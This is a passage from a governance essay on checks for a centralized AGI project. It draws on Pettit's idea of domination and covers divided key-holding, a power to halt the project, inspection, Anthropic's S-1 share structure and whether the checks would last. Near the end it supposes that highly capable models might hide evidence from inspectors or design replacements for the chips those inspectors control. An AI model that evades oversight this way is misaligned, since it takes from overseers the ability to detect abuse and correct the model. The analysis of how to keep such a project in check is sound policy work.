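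A person with an *m* that high would rather face a one in six chance of takeover than be certain to live under leaders who held unchecked power but never abused it. Many people would not, and for them the project is still better than the race. A project with strong checks would be even better, because its expected loss is 0.125, compared with 0.225 for the race, and both carry the same chance of unchecked power.

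### Which checks would answer the complaint?

Compensating people for the risk would not be enough, since a slave who is paid still has a master. Maheshwari and Nyholm would give the people at risk a say in the decisions and the means to hold decision-makers to account. Pettit calls this sort of protection *antipower*.

On Pettit's account, a state dominates people if it can stop them from leaving, single out individuals for worse treatment or impose whatever general laws it likes. Nobody could leave the reach of an AGI project, which suggests that the other two powers would need especially strict limits. Independent courts would have to be able to stop the project from using AI against particular people, and the public would need some control over its general policies.

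Pettit also proposes a *tough-luck test*. When a government builds a prison near someone's home, she should have good reason to think that she was just unlucky, and that the decision did not depend on officials' hostility or indifference toward her. She has good reason to think this if she has an equal share in a system that constrains the officials. If an American AGI project refused to supply Nigeria with a new medicine, a Nigerian patient would not have good reason to think this, because she would have no share in controlling the project.

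**Divided authority.** Simpson describes three officials who must turn their keys at once to launch a nuclear strike. An AGI project could similarly require approval from a government, a foreign partner and a court before its AI carried out certain orders. None of them could then give those orders at will, though all three together could. If two had already agreed, the third would decide the matter alone. The key holders would therefore need to have different interests and answer to different people. Under MacAskill's plan for an international project, the United States would need a partner's agreement only for the largest decisions.

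Outside inspectors could tell the public about a secret loyalty in an AI system or a hidden training run. But their reports alone would leave the project's power unchanged, so inspection reduces domination only if somebody can act on the findings.

**A power to halt** the project would come closest to answering the complaint, provided that the project could not remove it. The project's leaders could ignore an order to stop, so it would be safer for outsiders to control part of its computing power or electricity and renew their permission every month. The project would then stop unless the outsiders acted. Kolodny worries that whoever can check a power will dominate people in turn. However, someone who could only halt the project could not use AGI to rule people, though they might deny people its benefits.

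Anthropic, a leading AI company, has tried to build checks into its own structure. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public, a trust meant to have no financial interest in the company elects a majority of the board. The seven co-founders jointly control a single share that carries 50.1 percent of the vote on most other matters. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that if most of the founders cannot agree, this share's votes follow those of public shareholders. The share expires once the company that holds it has had fewer than three founders remaining for 90 days. After that, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, directors will serve staggered three-year terms. This would make it harder for an outsider to seize the board, but also harder to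 replace a bad board quickly.

These rules protect the company from its investors, and no founder controls the deciding share alone. The trust is a weaker check on the founders. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the filing to mean that they can overrule the trust if the employees agree. Anthropic must legally consider the interests of people its conduct affects, but the rules give those people no vote. For them, the main check is the US government, which forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June. A national AGI project would have no government above it that could force it to do the same.

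### Would the checks last?

Formal authority can fail even without AGI. OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Stokel-Walker (2026) recalls in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that Altman returned four days later, after staff revolted and investors applied pressure, and that most of the directors who had removed him left. Whether or not the board was right, the staff could overrule it because the company needed them. A project whose AI did the engineering would have less reason to fear a walkout.

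Hadshar and Davidson, in their report for Forethought, ask what would in practice stop a centralized project from ignoring its checks once it was very powerful. A company that loses customers to a rival suffers regardless of what its leaders think of competition, but a project that breaks its own charter suffers only if someone outside can still penalize it.

*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* makes a similar point about central banks. Legislators can let a bank set interest rates independently, partly because they can still change its mandate. They would lose that control if they could no longer understand what the bank was doing or make it obey. Inspectors of an AGI project could lose control in the same way if the project's models became much more capable than the inspectors' own. The models might hide evidence from them or design replacements for the chips the inspectors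 controlled.

Outsiders would therefore need advanced AI themselves. Hadshar and Davidson suggest that a leading developer could be required to sell other developers the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one. If effective computing power grew tenfold each year, the outsiders would be about a year behind. A one-year lag might be short enough for them to detect abuse while progress was gradual, but could be far too long once AI was improving itself. Hadshar and Davidson also propose that private companies adapt and sell the project's models, so that the project itself could be limited to initial training and safety testing.

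Sharing models in this way would bring back some of the dangers the merger was supposed to reduce, because thieves would have more targets and the other developers might start racing again. But the founders could accept some added danger. If *d* = 0.5 and strong checks cut the risk of autocracy from 15 to 5 percent, the risk of takeover could rise from 10 to almost 15 percent before the checks did more harm than good, even without counting *m*.

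Before the project could defeat any outside body, its founders would have to give outsiders the power to halt it and let them test that power by shutting the project down. Once the project could defeat any outside body, its leaders would be bound by new limits only if they chose to be, and they could change their minds. The founders would also have to stop building more capable models if the outsiders could no longer keep up.
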